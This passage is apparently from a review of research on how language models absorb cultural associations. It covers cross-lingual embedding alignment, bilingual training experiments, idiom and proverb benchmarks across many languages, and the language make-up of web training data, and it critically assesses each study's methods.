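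A single pair of opposites is a crude measure. "Collective" also appears in phrases such as "collective bargaining", so the direction from "individual" to "collective" may partly reflect an association with trade unions. Kozlowski and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging several pairs. For wealth, they combined rich and poor with priceless and worthless, prosperous and bankrupt, and other pairs. On the resulting scale, golf and tennis fell on the rich side and boxing on the poor side.

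They also compared such scales with ratings from 398 people in the United States, who scored 59 items for class, race and gender. For example, people rated how working-class or upper-class a steak is, from 0 to 100. The words' positions on the scales correlated with these ratings, so the method recovers associations that people recognise. However, an association between golf and wealth doesn't show whether people admire golfers.

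### The same word in different languages

If a word and its translations appeared in the same contexts in every language, training on more languages would give a model few new associations. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested whether they do for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia.

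To compare English "beautiful" with French "beau", they first found the 100 words on their list that were closest to "beautiful" in English. They looked up the French translations of those words and measured how close each one was to "beau". The correlation between the two sets of similarities gave a score from English to French, $r_{E\to F}$. They then repeated the procedure starting from the French word's neighbours and averaged the two scores:

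$$a=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{E\to F}+r_{F\to E}\right)$$

The closest English neighbours of "beautiful" included "colourful" (similarity 0.55) and "love" (0.53). Their French translations were much less similar to "beau" (0.22 and 0.32). Differences like these lower the alignment.

Numbers, units of time and common family terms aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "move" 0.14 and "feather" 0.12. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to tightly organised systems. For example, gender and generation largely determine how "daughter", "mother" and "grandmother" relate to one another.

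These scores look low partly because the method is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using embeddings from two collections of English text, the average alignment was only 0.53. A score of 0.37 for "dog" is therefore fairly high. The scores correlated with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are, but only at 0.33. They are therefore more reliable as averages over many words than for any one word.

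Words aligned better between languages whose cultures were more similar. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity with 92 non-linguistic traits from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. The traits include how people get their food, whom they marry and how they organise their communities. The regression coefficient for cultural similarity was 0.20, and it was 0.25 after controls for geographical distance and shared linguistic history.

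This is good evidence that text carries traces of its writers' way of life, but the traits are customs and institutions rather than values. The link to culture was strongest for words about food and drink, at a correlation of 0.29, and also clear for time, animals and the body. It was weakest, and not statistically significant, for emotion, where one might expect values to appear, and for thinking, motion and basic actions.

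Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings, such as those about food and the body, varied less across 35 languages than abstract ones such as "injustice" and "democracy". Across ten groups of words ordered from most abstract to most concrete, concreteness correlated with similarity between languages at 0.82 in Wikipedia text. Thompson and colleagues had found no significant relationship between concreteness and similarity. If Lewis and colleagues are right, the words whose meanings vary most between languages are the kind people use to discuss values.

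Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to method. They compared each of 10,000 sampled words with all the others, whereas Thompson and colleagues used a shorter list and compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours. Lewis and colleagues also found that languages agree more about relationships within a subject than between subjects. Most languages group foods together, for instance, but they differ in how closely they link food to religion or family. A comparison limited to near neighbours would therefore miss much of that variation. Conceptual metaphors also connect distant subjects, but Lewis and colleagues did not test whether metaphors cause the differences.

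*Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a more recent study, compared 196 concepts in 81 languages using two multilingual models. Social and cultural concepts were more alike across languages than concepts of nature and motion, although neither group was close to identical. In one model the dissimilarity scores were 0.874 for social and cultural concepts and 0.924 for nature and motion, and the other model showed a similar gap. Because each model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, training may have made some meanings more similar than they are in embeddings trained separately for each language. Which kinds of meaning vary most is still unsettled.

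All of these studies have to separate how people use words from what they write about. The French and Persian Wikipedias cover different topics, so their embeddings could differ even if equivalent words meant the same thing in both languages. Lewis and colleagues therefore also studied 38,500 English essays by learners with 35 native languages, written in response to the same 28 prompts. For all 35 languages, essays by people who shared a native language were more alike than essays by people who didn't. The effect was smaller among learners who wrote better English. Lewis and colleagues call these traces of a native language "semantic accents".

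Comparing the essays controls for vocabulary, grammar and broad topic, but not for differences in the writers' experiences. A student from Athens describing a memorable holiday will probably mention different places and foods than a student from Beijing. Lewis and colleagues leave open how much of the variation comes from experience and how much from accidents of language, such as one word having two unrelated meanings.

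### Adding a second language to a model

The studies of separate embeddings show that text in different languages contains different associations, but they can't show whether a model that learns two languages carries associations from one into the other. Comparing existing models doesn't help much, because they differ in size, data and training as well as in their languages. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) therefore trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, tokenizer and training procedure. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

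Two models trained separately have unrelated coordinate systems, much like two maps of a city with north pointing in different directions. The researchers took 3,000 common English words and found the rotation that best matched one model's vectors to the other's. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, including individualism and collectivism, obedience and autonomy, and white and red. For a contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is:

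$$D_i=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\left|\langle x_w^a,\hat u_i^a\rangle-\langle x_w^b,\hat u_i^b\rangle\right|$$

$C$ is the set of test concepts, $x_w$ is a model's vector for concept $w$, and $\hat u_i$ is that model's direction for the contrast. The angle brackets denote the projection described above. Suppose a second invented model has the same direction but puts "career" at $(3,3)$ and "family" at $(4,3)$. Their projections are 4.2 and 4.8, which differ from the first model's by 1.0 and 0.2, so the average disagreement is 0.6.

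Even two English-only models disagree if they start from different random seeds, which set their initial parameters. The researchers measured this ordinary disagreement and subtracted it:

$$\Delta D=D(\text{English-only},\ \text{bilingual})-\bar D(\text{English-only},\ \text{English-only})$$

A positive result means that adding a language changed the model by more than a change of seed typically does.

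Adding a language also means either training for longer or using less English, so the researchers compared each bilingual model with English-only models of two training lengths. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on the other language, with about 49 million tokens in each half. The English-only model trained for either 1,500 steps, to match the amount of English, or 3,000, to match the total. The researchers ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones.

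| Held equal | English documents | Disagreement between seeds | Median excess for bilingual models | Excess as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). It appeared by the first saved checkpoint, at 500 steps, and persisted to the end of training.

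The researchers also looked at where in the model the disagreement arises. A model first turns each token into a fixed vector, then revises that vector through a series of layers, 12 in this case, using the surrounding words. The disagreement was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again near the output. This peak remained after the researchers scaled all vectors to the same length. Since the last layers lead directly to the model's prediction, a disagreement that shrinks there might have less effect on what the model writes.

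### How strong the evidence is

The shift is small. When both models had seen the same amount of English, a second language added only 7 or 8% to the disagreement that a new seed alone would have caused. The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from three distinct pairs of English-only models at each training length. At 1,500 steps, the pairs' disagreements had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the effect. The 32 positive results are weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, because they share these baselines, and a baseline that was too low by chance would raise many of them together.

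Neither comparison isolates the second language completely. In the first, the bilingual model trained for twice as long, and disagreement between seeds grows with training, from 2.26 to 3.20. In the second, the bilingual model saw half as much English, which could explain why the excess was larger. The effect appears in both comparisons, which is reassuring because neither problem alone can explain both results, but extra training could have produced the first result and missing English the second.

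The rotation adds less to the evidence than the researchers imply. Rotating a model's vectors changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them, so it can't change a word's projection onto a direction that rotates with it. The researchers report the same average excess, 0.386, whether they fitted the rotation to the input vectors or to the later layers, but the formula guarantees that the two figures match. A more flexible transformation, which can stretch the vectors as well as rotate them, was a real test because it could have removed the excess, which instead remained at 0.580.

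### Whether the shift is cultural

Mukherjee and colleagues included 100 common physical terms, such as names of body parts, as a control. If a second language mainly brought in cultural associations, these words should have moved less than concepts from religion, family or food. They moved more, with an average excess of 0.483 compared with 0.386 for the main list, so the researchers describe the effect as a general change in representation rather than a specifically cultural one.

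Physical words aren't free of culture, which makes them a less decisive control. Japanese speakers place anger in the belly and Zulu speakers in the heart, and Thompson and colleagues found that the alignment of body words follows cultural similarity. But a weaker control isn't evidence that the shift is cultural, and there is a simpler explanation. A small model that has to fit two languages into the same parameters may represent everything in English somewhat differently, including words with no cultural significance. Mukherjee and colleagues list such competition for parameters among the possible causes.

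The direction of the shifts would be better evidence than their size. The paper opens with a wedding dress, which a model might place closer to red or to white depending on its second language. Brides in China traditionally wear red, so a consistent shift towards red in models trained on Chinese would suggest that they had absorbed something about Chinese weddings. The researchers show twelve cases in which different languages moved a concept towards opposite ends of a contrast. However, they trained each bilingual condition with only one seed, and two English-only models can also differ in either direction by chance. They also did not test whether the shifts matched what speakers of each language think.

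The contrasts are rough. Each depends on a single pair of words that the researchers chose, such as "dragon" and "eagle", without the averaging that Kozlowski and colleagues used. Some of the test concepts are also phrases that people rarely write, such as "extended mother" and "sacred curse".

### Language or content

The added text may have changed the models through its subject matter rather than its language. Mukherjee and colleagues took their data from *BabyBabelLM*, a collection meant to resemble the language children encounter as they grow up. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), who compiled it, were limited to text they could find and legally share. The Chinese portion includes questions from the national college entrance exam, the Dutch portion includes 25 years of high-school exams, and the French portion includes subtitles from more than 1,500 episodes of the cartoon *Caillou*.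 The Dutch text therefore covers exam subjects more than the French text does, and that difference alone could change a model's associations.

Jumelet and colleagues warn that these differences may confound comparisons between languages, and one of their results suggests that the differences matter. Adding English to their Dutch model slightly lowered its score on a knowledge test, although it helped with most other languages. They suspect that the English text diluted the useful exam material. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that, in comparisons of emotional meaning, differences between embeddings may reflect the choice of texts rather than the cultures. Thompson and colleagues' low score for English compared with itself also suggests that the choice of texts affects comparisons.

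Some differences in content are cultural. If Indonesians write more about extended families than Germans do, a model that learns this from Indonesian text has learned something about Indonesia. But a dataset compiler's choices may have little to do with the culture. The French children's books in *BabyBabelLM* include translations of *Treasure Island*, *Alice in Wonderland* and *White Fang*, from which a model would learn French words but largely British and American stories.

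Two further experiments would help to separate the effect of language from that of content. Researchers could train one model on English plus documents in a second language, and another on English plus English translations of those documents. If both models shifted equally, the content would be responsible. Researchers could also translate one set of documents into all eight languages, so that only the language varied. The results would matter to anyone who hopes to make models less Anglo-American by adding languages, because if content causes most of the shift, English text by Nigerian or Indian writers could help more than English novels translated into French.

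Mukherjee and colleagues measured the shift only in the models' internal representations, not in their answers. A model might place "obedience" slightly nearer to "duty" and still give the same advice to a teenager who disagrees with her parents. Other experiments test for effects on answers more directly, by fine-tuning a model in one language and then questioning it in another.

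## Whether models understand figurative speech and keep its cultural meaning

A model that doesn't understand a proverb is unlikely to learn much from the proverb's advice. Researchers have tested models' understanding in several ways, and a model that passes one kind of test may fail another.

### Four abilities

The simplest ability is recall, or knowing an idiom's meaning without context. Vietnamese speakers say *bắt cá hai tay*, "to catch fish with both hands", of someone who greedily wants several things at once. Almheiri and colleagues give models idioms like this one and ask them to choose the figurative meaning from four answers. The wrong answers for this idiom are a talent for two-handed fishing, hard work on several jobs at once, and catching two actual fish.

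Interpretation means working out what a speaker intends in context. In *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023) show models a short conversation that contains a proverb, along with two readings of it. In an Indonesian example, someone says their boss penalised them even though they admitted a mistake, and adds that "the rice has become porridge". The model has to decide whether the speaker can still change the boss's reaction. The answer is no, because porridge cannot become rice again.

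Using a figurative expression means choosing one that fits. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving models a sentence in Egyptian Arabic and asking which of two idioms belongs in it. In an invented English equivalent, the sentence would be about a man who told his sister about her surprise party, and the choices would be "spilled the beans" and "broke the ice".

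Preservation means keeping a proverb's norm when writing freely. Alshaalan and colleagues ask models for a story of 120 to 200 words that includes a given proverb once and ends with a moral. The model has preserved the norm if a reader would take the same advice from the story as from the proverb. Of the four abilities, preservation is the most closely related to values, but it is also the hardest to score, and most studies have tested the other three abilities with multiple-choice questions.

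### Two early collections

*Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (Kabra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MABL, a collection of 6,366 figurative expressions. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian, Javanese, Kannada, Sundanese, Swahili and Yoruba wrote its metaphors and similes. In one Kannada item, something is as crispy as a dosa, and the model chooses whether this means "it is crisp" or "it is not crisp". The researchers had first tried translating an English collection, but many items made little sense in other cultures. An American had written "as classic as pancakes for breakfast", which most people in Japan would take to mean that something is not classic.

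The researchers trained a model called XLM-R on English examples of the task. It then scored 81.5% in English, 78.1% in Indonesian and 58.1% in Kannada, where guessing would give 50%. To find out why the scores differed, they translated the other languages' items into English by machine and tested the model again. This splits the shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{language gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{translated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}$$

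$$\text{concept gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{English items}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{translated}}$$

Translation raised the Swahili score from 58.2% to 75.3%, a language gap of 17.1 points, and left a concept gap of 6.2. In Kannada, translation helped by only 5.6 points and left a concept gap of 17.8. The model apparently had trouble mainly with reading Swahili, while the Kannada comparisons remained difficult even in English. This fits the content of the two collections, since Swahili shared the most images with English of the seven languages, including many references to Christianity, whereas the Kannada writers drew on Hinduism and local food. The concept gap is probably too large, though, because it includes translation errors. The researchers checked Google Translate's Hindi translations of 100 English metaphors and found that 40% were wrong.

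MAPS, a collection by Liu and colleagues, has 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Chinese and Indonesian, each with a conversation. The researchers tested recall by removing a proverb's last word and asking the model to supply it. Models that completed more proverbs were not reliably better at interpreting them. The researchers also translated the Chinese items into English, corrected the translations by hand and replaced Chinese names with English ones. They defined a "culture gap" as how far a model's accuracy on these translated items fell below the higher of its scores on the original Chinese and English items. The gap was 5.7 points for mT0, a multilingual model, and 19.4 for Meta's Llama 2. Some of it may not be cultural, because translation destroys a proverb's fixed wording, and a model that knew the Chinese original might fail to recognise it.

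Some early failures came more from the wording of the question than from the proverbs. Most of the models that had done well did badly when Liu and colleagues asked what the speaker did *not* mean. In a similar test in 2025, Attia and colleagues asked 22 newer models to pick the wrong explanation instead of the right one. Average accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.7% on Arabic proverbs and from 76.3% to 71.0% on Egyptian idioms.

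### Idioms in 18 languages and dialects

MABL and MAPS tested models that are now obsolete. MIDI, a 2026 collection of idioms by Almheiri and colleagues, is larger in scope and tests much stronger models. Its main test presents an idiom in a sentence or a short dialogue. If the idiom can also be read literally, the test includes contexts for both readings. In English, one item might describe a colleague who spilled the beans about a merger, and another a cook who spilled the beans on the kitchen floor. The model chooses between the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning and a wrong version of each, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

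Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5% overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 74.4%. The best model with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 3, scored 71.0%. The researchers divided the languages into three groups by how much digital text they have:

| Accuracy (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, figurative | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2, literal | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
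| Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |

The high-resource languages are Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The medium-resource ones are Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The other twelve, including Yoruba, Tamil and Javanese, are low-resource.

Gemini's overall accuracy was lowest in the high-resource languages, at 69.4%, compared with 90.2% in the medium-resource ones and 73.9% in the low-resource ones. It scored 71.5% in Chinese and 79.5% in Yoruba. These overall scores alone are not enough to conclude that more training text makes models worse.

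One reason is that literal readings are much harder for models, and their share differs between languages. Literal items make up half of the Chinese set, a quarter of the Yoruba set and none of the Vietnamese set. A model that got 95% of figurative items and 45% of literal items right in every language would be equally good at all three, but it would score 70% in Chinese, about 83% in Yoruba and 95% in Vietnamese.

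The mix of items explains only part of the difference. If literal and figurative items counted equally in every group, Gemini's medium-resource score would fall from 90.2% to 85.7%, still 16 points above its high-resource score. The rest comes from Gemini's poor performance on literal readings in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Its training data may have used these idioms figuratively so often that it gives the figurative reading even when there is evidence for the literal one.

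Almheiri and colleagues found some support for this when they gave models an idiom without context and had them choose between its literal and figurative meanings, both of which were correct. Gemini chose the figurative meaning 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 77% of the time. Mixtral, an older model from the French company Mistral, had almost no preference. It was the best of the nine models at literal readings, with 64% correct, but got only 51% of the figurative ones right. A model can therefore score low on literal items because it strongly favors figurative meanings, so a low score is weak evidence of whether it has learned the idiom.

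Some of the literal items are also flawed. The annotators wrote the answer options to suit the dialogues, and the literal option doesn't always fit the separate sentence, especially in Japanese. Native speakers who took a sample of the test answered every Japanese dialogue question correctly but only 78% of the Japanese sentence questions. But these flaws can't explain most of the problem, because across the eight sampled languages with literal items, native speakers got 89% of those items right and Gemini got 59%.

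The recall test gives a clearer picture of the resource gap because it has no literal readings:

| Recall without context (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 97.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 96.4 | 86.9 | 67.3 |

All three models score lower on idiom knowledge in languages with less text, but the size of the drop varies widely between models. From the high-resource to the low-resource group, scores fall by about 6 points for Gemini, 14 for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Gemma 3.

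In another version of the test, the researchers supplied the context and the idiom's meaning in English. Gemini then scored 97.5% in the low-resource languages and GPT-5.2 scored 95.6%. This almost gives away the answer, but the model still has to read the options in the idiom's own language. In low-resource languages, these two models therefore seem to fail mostly because they don't know particular idioms. Weaker models have a more basic problem. On the sampled Yoruba items, native speakers scored 96%, Gemini scored 89% and the best model with downloadable weights scored 23%, which is no better than guessing. The sample had only about ten Yoruba idioms, but the same models did about as badly on the full set.

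Neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro is its developer's newest model, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test and covers 39,838 proverbs in 12 languages and 18 regional varieties. Seven models had to explain each proverb in English, assign it to one of 20 categories and supply an equivalent proverb in another language. Proprietary models did much better than the others, but all seven had trouble with dialects, low-resource languages and culturally specific proverbs. Assigning categories and finding equivalents were especially hard.

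The scoring of equivalents may be too strict. Each proverb has a single approved English match, but often more than one would do. Indonesians say that bamboo shoots are not far from the clump, meaning that children resemble their parents. If the approved match were "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree", a model that answered "Like father, like son" would fail the exact-match test. The categories have a similar problem, since a proverb about learning honesty from experience could belong under ethics or wisdom.

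### Knowing the words of a proverb

Models can often identify the meaning of a proverb that they cannot complete. Attia and colleagues removed the last word of English and Arabic proverbs and asked their 22 models to supply it. On average, the models completed 75.4% of the English proverbs but only 10.7% of the Arabic ones. Yet they chose the right explanation for 86.6% of the Arabic proverbs, compared with 90.9% of the English ones. The completion scores may exaggerate how unfamiliar the Arabic proverbs were, because the proverbs came from 20 varieties of Arabic and speakers often have several versions of the same saying.

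The reverse also happens. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 100 common Italian proverbs. The models first completed each proverb freely, then chose its ending from a list. In a harder version, the researchers left the true ending off the list, so the correct choice was "none of the other answers". Their example of a false ending for "Actions speak..." is "at higher volume compared to speech".

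Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 88% of the proverbs but got only 6% right in the harder version. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without a reasoning stage, fell from 93% to 46%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, fell only from 91% to 86%. When they erred, most models usually chose the literal paraphrase of the true ending. Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorised patterns than on meaning. However, a model that picks the paraphrase has evidently recognised the proverb. It has failed to follow the instruction to complete the proverb exactly, so the test measures careful reading at least as much as understanding.

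### From understanding to use

Attia and colleagues also compared how well models understand figurative speech with how well they use it. They built Kinayat, a collection of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. In the understanding test, a model sees an idiom and chooses between two explanations, so guessing would score 50%. The 22 models tested averaged 90.9% on English proverbs, 86.6% on Arabic proverbs and 76.3% on the Egyptian idioms.

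The larger gap is between Arabic proverbs and Arabic idioms, so the amount of Arabic the models had read can't explain it alone. Attia and colleagues suggest that proverbs are easier because their wording hardly varies, which helps a model to memorise them. The idioms are also shorter and contain fewer clues to their meaning. A proverb such as "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers" describes a whole situation, so a reader who has never heard it can guess that it warns against competing with experts.

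For the test of use, the researchers took 150 of the more familiar idioms. Average accuracy was 78.5% when models chose an explanation and 64.5% when they chose the idiom that fitted a sentence, a drop of 14.07 points. Allowing for guessing, this is a large difference, because the models' lead over chance fell by half. Weaker models were responsible for much of it:

| Accuracy on the same 150 idioms (%) | Understanding | Use |
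|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 88.7 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.7 | 44.0 |
| Average of 22 models | 78.5 | 64.5 |

The wrong answers in the two tests also came from different sources, so the results are hard to compare exactly. In the test of understanding, GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations without seeing the idioms. In the test of use, an Egyptian annotator chose a plausible but wrong idiom from the same collection. If the annotator's choices were more tempting, part of the drop in accuracy comes from harder questions. Accuracy on the test of understanding rose by 10.66 points to 89.2% when models were also given an example sentence, but this doesn't show that context would help them use idioms.

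Choosing between two idioms is still much easier than producing one at the right moment. The amount of model-written text that annotators changed while building these collections gives some idea of how well models do the latter. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 draft conversations for their proverbs, and their annotators replaced every draft in English, Chinese, Russian and Bengali. Attia's annotator changed 77 of 150 sentences by GPT-4.1, though some changes were small. Almheiri and colleagues used the newer GPT-5 for their dialogues, but the annotators for Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau and Yoruba had to rewrite nearly all of its text. Annotators have different standards, and some may have replaced acceptable drafts with versions they preferred. But GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, scored 87% on the Emirati questions, so a model can apparently recognise the right meaning of an idiom in a dialect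 much better than its predecessor could write a natural conversation around it.

Translating figurative speech is another way of using it, because the translator has to find words that have the same effect on a new audience. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), GPT-4.1 kept the figurative meaning of most of the sampled Moroccan Arabic expressions but sometimes translated too literally.

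### Whether cultural training improves figurative skill

If understanding a culture and understanding its figurative speech were one ability, training a model on either should improve the other. Attia (2026) tested this in *Culture Through Figurative Language*, a master's thesis that includes the comparison of 22 models. Attia fine-tuned four models, each with up to about nine billion parameters, on six Arabic datasets covering everyday cultural knowledge, proverbs and poetry.

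Training on cultural data raised scores on idioms by an average of 2.44% to 3.78%, while training on figurative language raised scores on cultural knowledge by only 0.37% to 0.93%. The two experiments used different datasets and tasks, so the larger gain does not show that cultural training transfers better. Multilingual models had more room to improve, while models designed for Arabic often got worse, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they could from the data.

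Training on poetry helped most consistently, improving models' understanding of both idioms and proverbs. Attia suggests that poetry teaches a general sensitivity to non-literal meaning. If so, a model could acquire this reading skill without learning much about Arab societies. Training also strengthened models' knowledge of everyday experience but made them less reliable on historical facts. The gains and datasets were small, so the results can't rule out a closer connection between culture and figurative speech, but they give little reason to treat idiom scores as a measure of general cultural knowledge.

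### Stories written from proverbs

Alshaalan and colleagues tested what happens when models write freely. They collected 414 proverbs with translations across 15 languages, and had four small models write about 13,000 stories from them. In the monolingual condition, the model received the original English or Arabic proverb. In the cross-lingual condition, it received a counterpart in another language. For each pair of stories, the researchers converted both texts into vectors and computed a semantic shift from the angle between them:

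$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(x_{\text{mono}},\, x_{\text{cross}})$$

A shift near 0 means the two stories have similar representations. The average shift was modest for all four models. Stories by different models were also similar, with cosine similarities between 0.78 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that models keep a proverb's meaning across languages but change how they tell the story.

These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Two stories about unrelated proverbs might also score highly, since both would be short, modern tales that end with a moral. The instructions made this more likely by asking for stories that were "engaging, modern, and culturally neutral", so leaving out cultural details such as falcons and caravans was consistent with the instructions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with instructions that allowed any style and cultural setting, the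 stories became more varied, but the differences between models stayed much the same.

The researchers also measured how strongly the people and things in a story are associated with power. They averaged the vectors for "dominant", "leader" and "control" to represent power, and those for "weak", "victim" and "oppressed" to represent weakness. An entity $e$ then receives the score:

$$S(e) = v(e)\cdot v_{\text{power}} - v(e)\cdot v_{\text{weak}}$$

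The power shift is the difference between its average scores in the two conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{Power}}(e) = S(e \mid \text{cross}) - S(e \mid \text{mono})$$

Suppose that in the monolingual stories the vector for "manager" has a product of 0.86 with the power vector and 0.80 with the weakness vector. Its score is the difference, 0.06. If the products in the cross-lingual stories are 0.84 and 0.81, the score is 0.03 and the shift is −0.03.

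Entities that act in the stories had about the same average score in both conditions. Entities that others act upon scored lower in the cross-lingual stories, a statistically significant difference. The words "control", "guidance" and "manager" scored higher in the monolingual stories, while "struggle" and "hardship" scored higher in the cross-lingual ones. It is unclear what this shows about culture, because hardship isn't a character who could have power over anyone. The score also depends more on a word's associations than on the plot, so a story in which a poor girl outwits a king might still give the king the higher score.

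The researchers illustrate their argument with four pairs of stories, but these pairs are not typical. They ranked the pairs with a formula that rewards both similarity and a change in roles:

$$\text{rank score} = \cos + 0.02\,\text{EntityShift} + 0.5\left(|\Delta_{\text{Power}}| + |\Delta_{\text{Agent}}| + |\Delta_{\text{Patient}}|\right)$$

EntityShift measures how much the two stories differ in the people and things they mention. The last two terms measure changes in who acts and who is acted upon. Among the top 500 pairs, 96% showed a change in who acts and 69% a change in power. The ranking favoured pairs with such changes, so these percentages don't show how common the changes are among all 6,346 pairs.

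The examples also cast doubt on whether the lesson stays the same. One pair of stories starts from the English proverb "More haste, less speed". In the monolingual story, a woman rushes to a job interview, forgets her documents and arrives exhausted. In the story from the Italian counterpart, *Affrettati con calma* ("hurry calmly"), a café worker succeeds by working quickly but calmly. The researchers treat this as a change in how the model tells the same lesson. But the Italian proverb is advice on how to work, whereas the English one is a warning against rushing, so a human writer might well have made the same change.

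In another pair, the model started from the Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on", which people use to recommend carrying on despite criticism. It wrote about a traveller who rescues an abandoned puppy, which later protects his caravan. The story keeps the dog and the caravan, but its lesson is that unexpected companions can help us reach our goals. From the German version, the model wrote about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions, which is closer to the original sense. By similarity score, this pair nevertheless ranked among the best examples of preserved meaning.

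Similarity between vectors is therefore poor evidence that a model has preserved a norm. A better test would remove the proverb and the closing moral from each story and ask native speakers what advice they take from it. Alshaalan and colleagues used no human judges and acknowledge that they can't tell whether members of each culture would find the stories authentic. Their largest model had only about eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might not have misread the proverb about the caravan.

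### Understanding a value and holding it

A model's failure to understand an idiom is weak evidence that it lacks the associated value. A model that had never seen the Egyptian proverb about water-sellers might still advise people to respect expertise, because it could have learned this from ordinary prose in any language. Many idioms also have no associated value. "Spill the beans" just means to reveal a secret, and someone who doesn't know the phrase may still have firm views about keeping secrets.

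Poor scores on idioms can still be a sign that a model knows little about speakers' values. A model that recognises few Yoruba idioms has probably learned from little Yoruba text, so it has also had fewer chances to learn what Yoruba speakers think about family or religion. But the lack of text would then explain both problems. The model's values might still be close to those of Yoruba speakers on some subjects, and only a direct comparison with their views would show which.

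Understanding an idiom isn't good evidence of holding a value either. Liu and colleagues test whether a model can tell what the speaker means, and the model gets the same credit whether or not it would give that advice itself. A model can explain "Spare the rod and spoil the child" correctly and then advise a parent not to hit their child, just as an anthropologist can explain a proverb about obeying one's elders without believing it. If understanding a proverb meant holding its values, a model that understood both "Many hands make light work" and "Too many cooks spoil the broth" would have to favour both large and small teams for the same job.

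Attia and colleagues tested attitudes more directly by asking whether Arabic expressions were positive, negative or neutral. Three Egyptian annotators all agreed on 104 of 150 idioms but only 105 of 198 proverbs. Where they agreed, the best model matched them on 85.6% of idioms and 74.0% of proverbs. Even a perfect score would show only that the model recognises an attitude. The annotators' disagreements also show that there is often no single attitude for a model to learn.

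Showing that proverbs pass on values to models would require a training experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model, removing proverbs about a subject such as obedience from one copy's training text, and then compare the copies' advice to parents and children. Of these studies, Attia's fine-tuning experiments come closest, but they measured models' knowledge of Arab cultures, not their advice.

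## Which languages and cultures the training data contain

Training data can be skewed in three separate ways: in how much text each language has, in whose places and customs the text describes, and in how much of it comes from machines instead of people. The amount of text in each language is the easiest to measure, but someone counting pages by language would record a machine-translated Swahili page about life in Japan only as Swahili text.

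### How much text each language has

Most estimates begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the copies away. Many developers build their pretraining data from these copies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in a March 2026 crawl. The last column below divides that share by the number of speakers, including second-language speakers, and scales the result so that English is 1.

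| Language | Share of pages (%) | Speakers (millions) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1,500 | 1 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 1,100 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 | 0.02 |
| Basque | 0.049 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 | 0.005 |

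Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers. German and Japanese have more pages per speaker than English, partly because the count of English speakers includes many people who use it as a second language. Tagalog has so few pages because most Filipino websites are in English and are counted as English text.

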